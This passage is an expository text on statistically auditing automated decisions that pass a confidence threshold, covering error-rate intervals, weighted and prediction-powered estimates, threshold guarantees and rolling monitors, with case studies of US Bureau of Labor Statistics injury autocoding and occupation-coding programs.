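Suppose the operator in the running example doesn't know that 200 of the accepted decisions are wrong. Reviewers have checked all 1,500 flagged cases and found 300 errors. Auditors who can't see the system's answers then check a random sample of 600 of the 8,500 accepted cases and find 14 errors, a rate of 2.33%. At that rate, the accepted cases contain about 198 errors, and the error capture rate is 300/(300 + 198), or 60%. Both estimates are close to the truth, but the operator can't know that, because a different random sample of 600 could easily have contained 9 errors or 20.

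### What 14 errors can show

Clopper and Pearson's standard exact method gives an interval containing the error rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For 14 errors in a sample of 600, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain 14 or more errors only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would contain 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

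| | Fewest errors | Best estimate | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among accepted cases | 1.3% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Errors among the 8,500 | about 110 | 198 | about 330 |
| Error capture rate | 73% | 60% | 48% |

The operator can therefore say that the threshold catches between half and three-quarters of the errors. Halving the width of this range takes about four times as many audits. If auditors checked 2,400 accepted cases and found 56 errors, the range for the capture rate would be about 54% to 67%.

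The interval is this narrow only because the auditors chose cases at random. The labels alone establish that 14 decisions were wrong. The 7,900 unchecked decisions could all be right or all be wrong, so the total could be anywhere from 14 to 7,914 errors. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two ranges in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. If the auditors had checked whichever 600 cases were easiest to find, the operator would have only the wider range.

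The calculation also treats the 600 cases as independent. Suppose they are ten payments from each of 60 shops, and errors tend to cluster because the system misreads certain shops. With a correlation of 0.1 between payments at the same shop, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, so the 600 cases give about as much information as 316 independent ones. The interval should then be about 40% wider.

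An audit that finds no errors still sets only an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* audited cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 audited cases contain no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Among 8,500 accepted cases, there could still be up to about 85 undetected errors.

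Good systems will often fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 audited cases without an error. An operator who plans to allow one error needs about 475 cases to support the same 1% limit. The operator has to choose the plan before the audit starts, because restarting the count after every error will eventually produce 300 correct cases in a row, even from a bad system.

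### Weights for unequal sampling

In the simple audit, every accepted case had the same chance of selection, so each audited case represents 8,500/600, or about 14, accepted cases. When the chances differ, a case that had probability π of being audited represents 1/π cases. The table applies this weighting to the three score bands and 850 labels from the earlier sampling plan. Its error counts are about what the auditors should expect to find.

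| Score | Cases | Audited | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 1,000 | 210 | 4.8 | 19 | 90 |
| 0.98 to 0.995 | 2,500 | 280 | 8.9 | 7 | 63 |
| Above 0.995 | 5,000 | 360 | 13.9 | 4 | 56 |
| Total | 8,500 | 850 | | 30 | 209 |

Without the weights, 30 errors in 850 cases would give an estimated error rate of 3.5% and 300 undetected errors, about 50% more than the actual number. The estimates would be too high because the plan deliberately took more cases from the band with the most errors.

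The variance of the weighted total is the sum over bands of

*N*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

where *N* is the number of cases in the band, *n* the number audited and *p* the error rate found. Here the standard error is about 39, which gives a rough 95% interval of 130 to 285 errors. Nearly half of the variance comes from the top band, where the estimate depends on just four errors.

The weights work even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the scores only sort cases into groups. Choi and colleagues tested this with the confidence that language models stated on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They sorted 8,000 answers from GPT-5.5, of which 80.5% were right, into bands by confidence, then repeatedly drew small samples and estimated the accuracy. When they divided 200 labels among the bands in proportion to the bands' size, the typical error of the estimate was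 2.46 percentage points. When they took an equal number of labels from each band instead, it was 4.56 points.

A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than ignoring the scores. Most of the answers were in a few bands, and equal division put too many labels in the others. Choi and colleagues also used all the answers to calculate the best possible division, and its error of 2.41 points was hardly lower than that of proportional division. An operator who doesn't know where the errors are can start with proportional division and lose little.

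### Combining cheap predictions with a few labels

Auditors can check only some of the accepted cases, but the system has already scored all of them. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both sources. For an error rate, the estimate is

average predicted error rate over all cases + average of (actual − predicted) over the audited cases,

where "actual" is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

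In the running example, the predicted chance of an error is 1 minus the confidence, and it averages 1.0% over the 8,500 accepted cases. Suppose it averages 1.1% over the 600 audited cases because the sample happened to include slightly more doubtful ones. The estimate is then 1.0% + (2.33% − 1.1%) = 2.23%. The scores understate the error rate by more than half, but the understatement cancels out because it is in both averages. Using the scores therefore lowers the audited error rate of 2.33% by only 0.1 percentage points, which corrects for the unlucky draw.

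The operator can also multiply the predictions by a weight before entering them in the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, however biased the predictions are. With the best weight and a large pool of unaudited cases, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between predictions and errors. A correlation of 0.7 would halve the number of labels needed. If the predictions are useless, the best weight is zero, which gives the ordinary estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives sample-size formulas with the same property.

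When errors are rare among accepted cases, the correlation can be very low. Even if the predictions matched the true error rate in each of the three score bands, the squared correlation would be only about 0.027, which would save 16 of the 600 labels. The lowest band's 9% error rate is several times the average, but 91% of the decisions there are still right. Large savings would need a second source of predictions that can pick out individual errors.

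*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that simpler methods provide most of the benefit. It compared methods on three collections of human preferences between answers, and on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. Every item had a human judgment, so the researchers could hide the judgments, reveal a quarter of them and measure how far each method's estimate was from the full average.

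On the preference data, using the automatic scores to correct the estimate from an unstratified sample reduced its mean squared error by about 4% to 38%. After the researchers divided the items into ten score bands and sampled each in proportion to its size, even the best linear correction, calculated with all the human judgments, reduced the remaining error by only 1.0–5.3%. Both methods use the same information, so an operator who has used one gains little from adding the other.

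Liu and colleagues also used the scores to set how many labels each band received, assigning fewer where the scores implied near-certainty. Across the 19 systems, this changed the mean squared error by anything from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top band were almost 1, so it received 5 labels instead of 25, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. An audit that labels too few answers in the highest score band runs the same risk.

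*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the formula also requires predictions from a model that did not learn from the audited cases; otherwise, the interval will be too narrow. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that standard intervals also miss the true value far too often when cases come in clusters, as the payments from 60 shops do, and provides a corrected formula.

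Some operators instead have a language model judge every decision and then correct its verdicts. If the judge accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and accepts a share *q* overall, the true accuracy is

(*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

The auditors use their labels to estimate *s* and *f*. On a set of questions with images, Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The formula's divisor is then 0.44, so any error in the numerator more than doubles. On text questions, only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model could have reduced the number of human labels needed, compared with checking a random sample directly. On the questions with images, none could. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but correcting them with the formula would have needed four times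 as many labels as direct checking. These results apply to this correction formula, not to prediction-powered inference, which can give a weak judge less weight.

### Why a chosen threshold looks too good

So far the threshold has stayed at 0.90. If the operator also uses the audit to choose a threshold, the error rate measured on the same cases will usually be too low.

Suppose at most 2% of accepted decisions may be wrong, and the operator tries dozens of thresholds on one labelled sample. At one of them, the true error rate is 3% and the sample contains 300 accepted cases. The operator should expect nine errors there, but about one time in five there will be six or fewer, and the threshold will seem to meet the limit. If the operator picks the lowest threshold that passes, it will tend to be one that produced unusually few errors in this sample. Its error rate will tend to be higher on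 new cases, which is why one of Alves and Vermeersch's thresholds missed its target on fresh data.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and measure its error rate once on another. The alternative is to use all the labels for both purposes and widen the confidence limits on the error rate to allow for the search over thresholds.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

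Geifman and El-Yaniv took the second route in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their method finds a low threshold whose true selective risk is, with high probability, below a limit the operator sets. The steps are:

1. Draw a random sample of cases that played no part in training the system, and label them.
2. Set the limit, such as 3%, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%.
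3. Sort the cases by score and start with the threshold that accepts half of them. Calculate an exact upper limit on the error rate among those cases.
4. If this upper limit is below 3%, try a threshold that accepts more cases. Otherwise try one that accepts fewer. Keep halving the range until it comes down to a single case, and use the last threshold that passed.

With 2,000 labelled cases, the halving takes 11 steps. The upper limit could be too low at any step, so the method divides the 5% by 11 and calculates each limit at 99.55% confidence. The table shows the first three steps for a sample that matches the running example.

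| Share accepted | Accepted cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 2.1% | Passes, so accept more |
| 75% | 1,500 | 22 | 1.5% | 2.5% | Passes, so accept more |
| 87.5% | 1,750 | 46 | 2.6% | 3.8% | Fails, so accept fewer |

The threshold of 0.90, which accepts 85% of cases, would also fail. Its true selective risk is 2.35%, which is under the limit, but with 2,000 labels the operator can only establish that it is below about 3.5%. The operator therefore accepts between 75% and 85% of cases and reviews more than it would if it knew the true risk. More labels would reduce this extra reviewing.

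The procedure guarantees that at least 95% of operators who follow it will get a threshold whose true error rate is within the limit. Dividing by 11 is safe if the error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. If the most confident decisions include many errors, as in the malware tests by Herzog and colleagues, it is safer to list the candidate thresholds in advance and divide the 5% by the number of thresholds listed.

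Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives a different guarantee. It needs a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. Selective risk can rise, because its denominator shrinks, but the number of decisions that are both accepted and wrong can't. The method therefore suits a limit on undetected errors as a share of all cases. The operator takes the lowest threshold at which

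(accepted errors in the sample + 1)/(sample size + 1) ≤ limit.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is an error.

The contract allows undetected errors in 2% of all cases. In the sample of 2,000, the threshold of 0.90 accepts 40 errors. The method adds one to both numbers, which gives 41/2,001, or 2.05%, and that is too high. Raising the threshold just past the lowest-scoring of those errors leaves 39, and 40/2,001 is just under 2%. The method adds no large margin for chance, so it still accepts almost as many cases as before.

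It can do this because its guarantee covers only the average. If many operators each drew a sample and set a threshold this way, their rates of undetected errors would average at most 2%. Each operator's true rate would typically lie between 1.4% and 2.6%, and almost half of the operators would be above 2%. A company that could lose a contract by exceeding the limit needs the kind of guarantee that Geifman and El-Yaniv provide.

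Both methods assume that future cases come from the same population as the sample, and the shift experiments with images and malware show how easily that assumption fails. Suppose 90% of accepted payments are domestic, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are foreign, with an error rate of 15%. The overall error rate is 2.4%. If foreign payments grow to 30% of the total, it rises to 5.2%, even though the system is as accurate as before on each kind of payment. A guarantee that the error rate is at most 3% would have been correct when the operator calculated it, but it would no longer hold, and the method would not detect the change.

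### READY: how much review does a target require?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of choosing on one set and testing on another to 16 AI agents. Each agent answered questions about 750 hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and had to give its confidence as a percentage.

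The researchers wanted 76% of final verdicts to be right after human review. They divided the cases at random into two sets of 375. They used one set to find the threshold that needed the least review. They used the other to calculate a lower limit on the accuracy of the final verdicts, using the exact method for accepted verdicts. They approved the threshold only if that limit was at least 76%.

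GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of verdicts right on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. GPT-5.4's threshold sent 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5's sent 29.6%, and both passed. Sonnet 5's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones better, with a failure AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

These percentages are higher than a 76% target requires because the researchers chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first set. Across all agents and a range of targets, 95% of thresholds chosen with that margin passed the test on the second set, compared with only 46% of those chosen without it. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the failures to selection bias, but that can't be the whole explanation. A threshold with a true accuracy of exactly 76% should fail about 95% of the time even if nobody searched for it, because the test requires strong evidence that the accuracy is higher. Much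 of the margin allows for sampling error.

At the 81% level, random review would have required checking about 48% of cases for either agent. Using the stated confidence therefore saved a useful amount of work, though many errors still got through. The reported figures imply that about 16% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts and about 22% of GPT-5.4's were wrong.

No one reviewed any of the flagged verdicts. The researchers instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases the threshold flagged. Clinicians might do worse on flagged records if the evidence in them is ambiguous. The difference between the two agents changed greatly when the researchers used other assumptions.

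| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Cases reviewed, GPT-5.4 | Cases reviewed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The ten-point gap almost disappears with perfect reviewers but grows to 27 points if reviewers are right 80% of the time, because each review corrects fewer errors and a poor ranking wastes more reviews. The study shows convincingly that an agent's accuracy alone doesn't determine the review workload. But how much the choice of agent matters depends on the reviewers' accuracy, which nobody measured.

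Chatrath and colleagues also picked this pair from the first set of cases as an example of similar accuracy with different ranking. In another pair, Qwen-3.7-Plus needed more review than MiniMax-M3, even though its confidence ranked its errors better. The two were equally accurate on the first set, but Qwen's threshold sent 61.9% of cases to review and MiniMax's only 33.9%. Qwen's stated percentages left no usable threshold close to the target, so the operator would have had to overshoot it. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five distinct percentages and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

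### Watching for change

An approved threshold can stop working, so the operator has to repeat the random check of accepted cases at regular intervals, which is called a rolling audit. Suppose auditors check 200 cases a month. At the current error rate of 2.35%, they will find 4.7 errors on average, and the operator investigates whenever they find ten or more. Even if the error rate stays the same, they will find ten or more in about 2% of months, so the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is about 22%. If the error rate doubles, they will find ten or more slightly less than half the time, so the operator will typically need about two months to notice.

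Checking the results more often doesn't solve the problem, because an operator who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every audited case will almost certainly see it exclude the true rate eventually. Sequential tests allow for constant checking.

One such test keeps a running tally that starts at 1. Suppose the error rate should be no higher than 3%, and the operator wants to know quickly if it reaches 6%. Each error found multiplies the tally by 0.06/0.03 = 2, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.94/0.97, or about 0.969. If the true rate is 3%, the average multiplier is 0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969 = 1, so the tally does not tend to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it. If the true rate is 6%, the tally will usually reach 20 after about 250 to 300 audited cases.

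This test can be slow to detect a rise in the error rate after a long period of few errors. After 1,000 audited cases at 2.35%, the tally would typically have shrunk to less than a millionth. If the rate then rose to 6%, the tally would take about 1,400 more audits to reach 20. Operators can avoid this delay by resetting the tally to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But with repeated resets, a false alarm will eventually occur by chance, so the alarm level has to be well above 20 to keep false alarms rare.

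A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as labels arrive, that all contain the true rate with 95% probability. The operator can therefore check the interval constantly and stop labelling as soon as it is narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence sequences with weighting and model predictions. As each case arrives, the method uses language models' judgments to estimate how unpredictable the human label is, and audits unpredictable cases more often. Every case has at least a minimum chance of being audited, and each human label is weighted in inverse proportion to its case's chance.

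Their method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide on data about which of two chatbot answers people preferred, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. About 385 labels from a simple random sample are enough for a 95% interval that wide if the operator calculates it only once, so being able to check the interval at any time takes more than twice as many labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library, GLIDE, that includes monitors based on confidence sequences.

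The method also assumes that the rate it estimates never changes. If the error rate rises after a year of audits, it averages the new results with the old ones, so the interval moves slowly. A monitor should therefore drop old audits after a fixed period, or test against a fixed limit as the running tally does.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

All of these monitors need a steady supply of ground truth. A hospital that uses software to detect brain haemorrhages may want a warning sooner than its auditors can provide one. Several methods are meant to estimate accuracy from the scores alone.

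The simplest method uses the average confidence as the estimated accuracy, which is too high if the system is overconfident, as in the running example. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, doesn't need calibrated scores. The operator takes a labelled sample in which, say, 5% of decisions are wrong, and finds the score that 5% of cases fall below, perhaps 0.72. If 9% of next month's cases score below 0.72, the estimated error rate is 9%.

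In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use the idea to test statistically whether accuracy on new data is worse than on labelled test data by more than a chosen margin. They compute 12 numbers from the classifier's output for each case, including the highest class probability and the gap between it and the second highest. They train a logistic regression on separate labelled cases to convert these numbers to a probability that the decision is right. They then average this probability over the test data and over the new data, and compare the two averages. The result is "suitable" if there is statistically significant evidence that the new average is below the test average by no more than the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

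They ran almost 29,000 experiments on classifying satellite photographs by land use. In the 8,400 or so where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, the filter never marked the new data as suitable. It made some mistakes when the fall was smaller. These results are less decisive than that many independent experiments would be, because the experiments reuse 46 sets of new photographs and three trained classifiers in different combinations.

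In general, such methods assume what an operator wants to check, because they treat scores as evidence of accuracy. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate honest payments, and 100 additional frauds get through with a confidence of 0.99. The number of undetected errors rises from 200 to 300. Average confidence rises slightly, the share of cases with low scores falls slightly, and a monitor that uses only scores will show an improvement. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions about how the new data differ, nobody can ensure that the estimated probabilities are calibrated on those data, and that without such calibration their test gives no guarantee against false approvals.

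But average thresholded confidence and the suitability filter don't need the original scores to be calibrated. Both start from labelled cases, which can show that a confidence of 0.99 means 97% accuracy. Both methods assume that this relationship will stay the same. That assumption is reasonable when the mix of cases changes but each kind of case is as hard as before, for example when a clinic starts to send more blurred scans. It held well enough on the satellite photographs for the test to work without any correction.

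It is least reasonable where someone is trying to defeat the system, and Pouget and colleagues assume no deliberate manipulation. In the malware tests by Herzog and colleagues, most detectors flagged fewer apps than intended as they got worse at finding malware, so an operator who watched only the scores would have been reassured.

A label-free estimate may also be too coarse to detect a change that matters. If the error rate among accepted cases in the running example doubled from 2.35% to 4.7%, the system would make 200 more errors in 10,000 decisions, but overall accuracy would fall by only 2 percentage points. The suitability filter sometimes made mistakes with changes in that range.

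Pouget and colleagues recommend that operators periodically label a small sample of the new data, measure the error in the estimated accuracy, and adjust the margin accordingly. With 200 labels and an accuracy of about 95%, that measurement is uncertain by about 3 percentage points in either direction. It makes sense to bring the next audit forward when a label-free monitor raises an alarm, but not to postpone it just because there has been no alarm.

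## Records from coding, document and identification systems in routine use

Since 2014, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has let software classify workplace injuries when its confidence passes a threshold and left the rest to people. Its record covers a decade and includes a careful test against ground truth. The published figures give coverage for most years, but only bounds on selective risk and error capture. Tests of other occupation-coding programs are detailed enough to estimate both. A study of invoice processing at the Finnish software company Basware gives neither, but it shows that a better score can save a lot of work.

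### Coding workplace injuries

The bureau's Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects at least 200,000 short written accounts of injuries a year. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet gym floor while mopping and fractured an arm. The bureau gives this account one code each for occupation (janitor), nature of injury (fracture), part of body (arm), event (fall) and source (floor). Some accounts also get a code for a secondary source. There are about 800 occupation codes and 1,400 source codes. When people did all the coding, the first round took about 25,000 hours a year, according to Measure's *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*.

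The first automatic system used logistic regression, with a separate model for each kind of code. Each model used the words in the report to compute a probability for every possible code, then picked the most likely one. The threshold applies to each code separately, so the system can code the part of the body in a report while a person codes the event.

### Two tests with different right answers

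In the bureau's first test, three different trained coders recoded each of 1,000 reports without seeing the original codes. A match with the original code counted as correct. The coders matched the original occupation code 64.4% of the time, and the best machine method matched it 78.0%. For events, the figures were 47.6% and 49.2%.

That comparison was biased toward the machine, which had learned from codes produced by the same staff in the same year and could score well by repeating their habits. Measure (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing*, presented early results of this kind and said the bureau still needed a "gold standard".

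*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau made a set of ground-truth codes. The bureau took a random 1,000 reports from 2011, hid their codes and sent each report to three coding experts in different regions, who coded it from scratch without discussing it. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements. They found two reports too unclear for a reliable occupation code, and Measure left these out of the occupation results. The machine learned only from other reports.

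The table shows how often each method gave the experts' final code. The human column covers the whole 2011 process, including automatic consistency checks and reviews by regional and national staff.

| Code | Human process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature | 82.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.2% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
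| Source | 62.7% | 65.8% | 75.8% |

The first two columns come from Measure's slides and the third from the 2017 paper. The paper's figures for the first two columns differ from those in the slides by up to 1.6 points. With 1,000 reports, each percentage has a margin of error of about two to three points. The evidence that logistic regression beat people is therefore strong for occupation and event, but weaker for part of body and source.

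A machine can be more accurate than the coders it learned from, probably because the coders' mistakes are partly random. If most of them classify a job title correctly, the machine learns the majority's choice and applies it every time.

The results also show that the original codes were a poor standard for the first test, since nearly a third of the occupation codes and almost half of the event codes were wrong. Even experts found the work hard. Any two of them agreed on 70.4% of codes on average, which would mean that each was right about 84% of the time if they worked independently and rarely made the same mistake. Measure gives the example of a worker described only as "firefighter/paramedic", which is ambiguous because the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics.

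Whether the machine beat the human process also depends on what counts as an error. The first two digits of a code give the broad category. On those two digits alone, people were slightly better than logistic regression for events (82.1% against 81.4%) and sources (78.7% against 77.1%). The regression was right more often on the full code, but its mistakes were more likely than people's to be in the wrong broad category. The neural network beat both on every code, whether scored on two digits or in full.

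### Choosing the threshold

Measure's slides describe how to find the threshold by trial. For each threshold between 0 and 100%, the analyst takes the machine's code where its probability is above the threshold and the human code elsewhere, then compares the combined set with the experts' answers. The best threshold gives the largest number of correct codes. An invented example with 1,000 reports shows how this works.

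| Threshold | Coded by machine | Right | Coded by people | Right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 700 | 620 | 300 | 170 | 790 |
| 0.5 | 850 | 705 | 150 | 95 | 800 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 755 | 0 | 0 | 755 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 gives the machine another 150 reports. It codes 85 of them correctly, where people coded 75 correctly, so the total number of correct codes rises by 10. The last 150 reports, which score below 0.5, are better left to people. The 0.5 threshold therefore gives the best data overall, even though selective risk, the error rate among accepted codes, rises from 11% to 17%.

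This follows from Chow's rule when reviewers make mistakes. If review costs nothing and people have the same 68% chance of being right on every occupation code, the machine should keep any code with at least a 68% chance of being right. For events, the threshold would be 52%. Trying every threshold against the experts' answers is better than using these averages, because it reflects people's accuracy on the reports that are hard for the machine. This method also works if the probabilities are badly calibrated. The slides state that they were roughly equal to the true probabilities, but give no calibration error.

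The method has two weaknesses. If the analyst uses the same 1,000 reports to pick the threshold and to measure the result, the result will look slightly too good. The human codes also date from 2011, when staff coded every report. Staff who see only the difficult reports may do better because they have more time for each, or worse because they get less practice with ordinary ones.

### From 26% to 92%, then down to 81%

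*OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) reports that the bureau first used the software only to review codes assigned by people. The bureau began assigning codes automatically with the 2014 survey. The table combines Measure's figures up to 2018 with later figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*.

| Survey year | Share of codes assigned automatically | What changed |
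|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Occupation 26% | First use, with logistic regression |
| 2015 | Occupation 60%, nature 57%, part 42% | Two more kinds of code |
| 2016 | Occupation 75%, nature 70%, part 68% | Event and source added, at 14% to 25% |
| 2017 | Occupation 77%, nature 70%, part 68% | Event and source at 46% |
| 2018 (estimated) | Occupation 91%, nature 98%, part 96% | Neural network |
| 2019 | About 85% of all codes | All six kinds of code included |
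| 2020 | Lower | People coded all COVID cases |
| 2021–22 | About 92% of all codes | A newer type of network, with COVID cases in its training data |
| 2023 | 81% of all codes | New injury classification |

These shares measure coverage, which can rise because the machine improves or because the operator lowers the threshold. The figures don't show which happened, but the jump in 2018 does coincide with a network that had made 24% fewer errors than logistic regression in the gold-standard test.

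For 2020, staff coded every report that mentioned "covid" or "corona". The bureau said this was because the cases were new and numerous. It was a sensible precaution, because a network trained on earlier years could have given a new disease an old code with high confidence, and a keyword search can find such reports regardless of the confidence score.

Coverage fell in 2023 because the old training data had been converted to the new classification. Some cases didn't map neatly onto the new codes, so the bureau expected to automate less. Lower coverage is a reasonable response to inconsistent training data, because more of the doubtful codes go to people. But if the conversion had put a whole group of injuries under the wrong new code, the network would have assigned that code with high confidence, and coverage would not have fallen. The bureau could find such an error only by having experts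 code the cases afresh.

Measure's slides suggest guarding against such surprises by holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the machine on them. If the sample is random and people code it blind, this is a rolling audit. The slides don't give the sample's size or any results.

### What the published figures imply about errors

To choose a threshold by trial, the bureau had to work out how many codes above each threshold were wrong. Its web page, Measure's slides and the 2017 paper don't give these numbers or the thresholds. The paper reports accuracy only for when the machine codes everything.

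The number of errors a confidence score can catch depends on the system's accuracy and the share of cases it handles automatically. In the gold-standard test, the neural network got 78.6% of occupation codes right. In 2018, the bureau expected to assign 91% of occupation codes automatically with a network of the same kind. If accuracy was the same in 2018, then even with a perfect confidence score, 12.4% of all codes (91% minus 78.6%) would have been assigned automatically but wrong, which is 13.6% of the automatically assigned codes. With a score no better than chance, the error rate among those codes would have been the overall 21.4%.

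| Code | Automated in 2018 | Selective risk, perfect score | Selective risk, useless score | Most errors the threshold could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 91% | 13.6% | 21.4% | 42% |
| Nature | 98% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 22% |
| Part of body | 96% | 4.3% | 8.1% | 49% |

The threshold therefore sent at most about half of the machine's errors to people, and less than a quarter of its errors on nature of injury. This is a poor result for flagging errors, but the bureau wasn't trying to catch them all. People would have got about 32% of occupation codes wrong, so giving them more reports to code could have made the data worse.

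The limits also depend on how detailed the codes need to be. The network got the first two digits right for 90.2% of occupations, which puts the lowest possible selective risk at 0.9%. A researcher who needs only broad occupational groups might therefore find very few errors among the accepted codes.

### When coders see the machine's answer

The bureau's descriptions differ on what happens to a code after the machine assigns it. According to its web page, the machine assigns a code whenever confidence passes the threshold. In *NLP in Practice*, Boon, Tomson and colleagues (2024) list staff review of all predictions as a safeguard. Both could be true if the review is a light check of finished data. Measure told Nextgov (*How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data*, 2019) that automation gave staff more time to go over coded results and to contact companies for missing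 responses.

If staff do look at every code, their corrections could give an estimate of the error rate. That estimate would probably be too low, because people who see a suggested answer tend to accept it, as they did in the labelling experiments with GPT-4.

The bureau planned to study this effect. Kaplan (2021), in *Note to Reviewer*, sets out the design, in a file whose name suggests that it dates from April 2015. Participants would choose job titles for 24 fictional injury reports based on the gold-standard cases. A control group would see no suggestions, and the rest would see computer-generated ones under varying conditions:

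- The instructions described the program either as highly accurate or as still in testing and liable to make mistakes.
- The suggestions came with probabilities, with ranks or with neither.
- They appeared either before participants chose a code or afterwards, with a chance to change it.

In half of the trials, the probabilities or ranks would favour a job title that looked wrong, to show how readily people follow a bad suggestion. The participants were to be online workers with good records on categorisation tasks. The bureau had too few coders of its own for a large study, and it worried that a bad experience would put them off the real tool. The later slides by Measure, Oh, and Boon and colleagues report no results from the study.

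Those results matter particularly to an operator who uses a threshold, because coders then get only the reports on which the machine has low confidence. Any suggestions they see are the machine's least reliable, so suggestions that help on an average report could do harm on these reports.

### A household spending survey

The bureau also uses a threshold in its Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey, in which households write down what they buy. Boon and colleagues report that clerks used to take eight weeks to type in and code a month's 30,000 entries, and that 11.8% of their codes were wrong. The new system matches about half the entries to a dictionary. Random forests predict codes for others, and people review the low-confidence predictions, an estimated 10–20%.

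The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Autocoding open-ended text into item codes in the Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey* (2026) reports that assigning codes now takes over 70% less time, with no increase in misclassification. If at most 11.8% of finished codes are wrong and the system accepts at least 80% of entries without review, the error rate among accepted entries (the selective risk) is at most about 15%. It could be far lower, because reviewers may have made some of the errors.

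### Occupation-coding programs against experts

Health researchers use similar programs to turn job descriptions into occupation codes. Buckner-Petty, Dale and Evanoff (2018), in *Efficiency of autocoding programs for converting job descriptors into standard occupational classification*, tested two of them on 1,823 workers from studies of arm and hand disorders and 1,496 people from a telephone survey. Two people had coded each job independently and settled any differences.

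NIOCCS, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, returns only codes that score between 90 and 100. SOCcer, from the National Institutes of Health, always returns a code, and its score estimates the probability that an expert would have chosen the same one.

With information about the worker's industry, NIOCCS produced a detailed code for 84% of jobs in the first group and 76% in the second. Its codes matched the human coders' on 34.6% and 44.4% of all jobs, or about 41% and 58% of the jobs it coded. Anyone who read its scores as percentages would have expected at least 90% of its codes to be right. Even among codes with the maximum score of 100, kappa was only 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

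The scores still ranked the codes to some extent, because codes that scored below 100 had kappas of just 0.31 and 0.40. SOCcer's scores were much lower and closer to the truth. Codes that it scored below 0.2 had kappas of 0.19 and 0.25, and those above 0.4 had 0.49 and 0.65.

These results can be used to estimate how well a threshold of 0.4 would work for SOCcer. Kappa almost equals the share of matching codes here, because chance agreement is rare with hundreds of possible codes. For all of SOCcer's answers, for example, the kappas were 0.31 and 0.41, and the matching shares were 31.3% and 41.8%.

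| SOCcer, threshold of 0.4 | Arm and hand studies | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 38% | 34% |
| Selective risk | about 51% | about 35% |
| Flag precision | about 81% | about 72% |
| Error capture rate | about 72% | about 80% |
| Errors that random review would catch | 62% | 66% |

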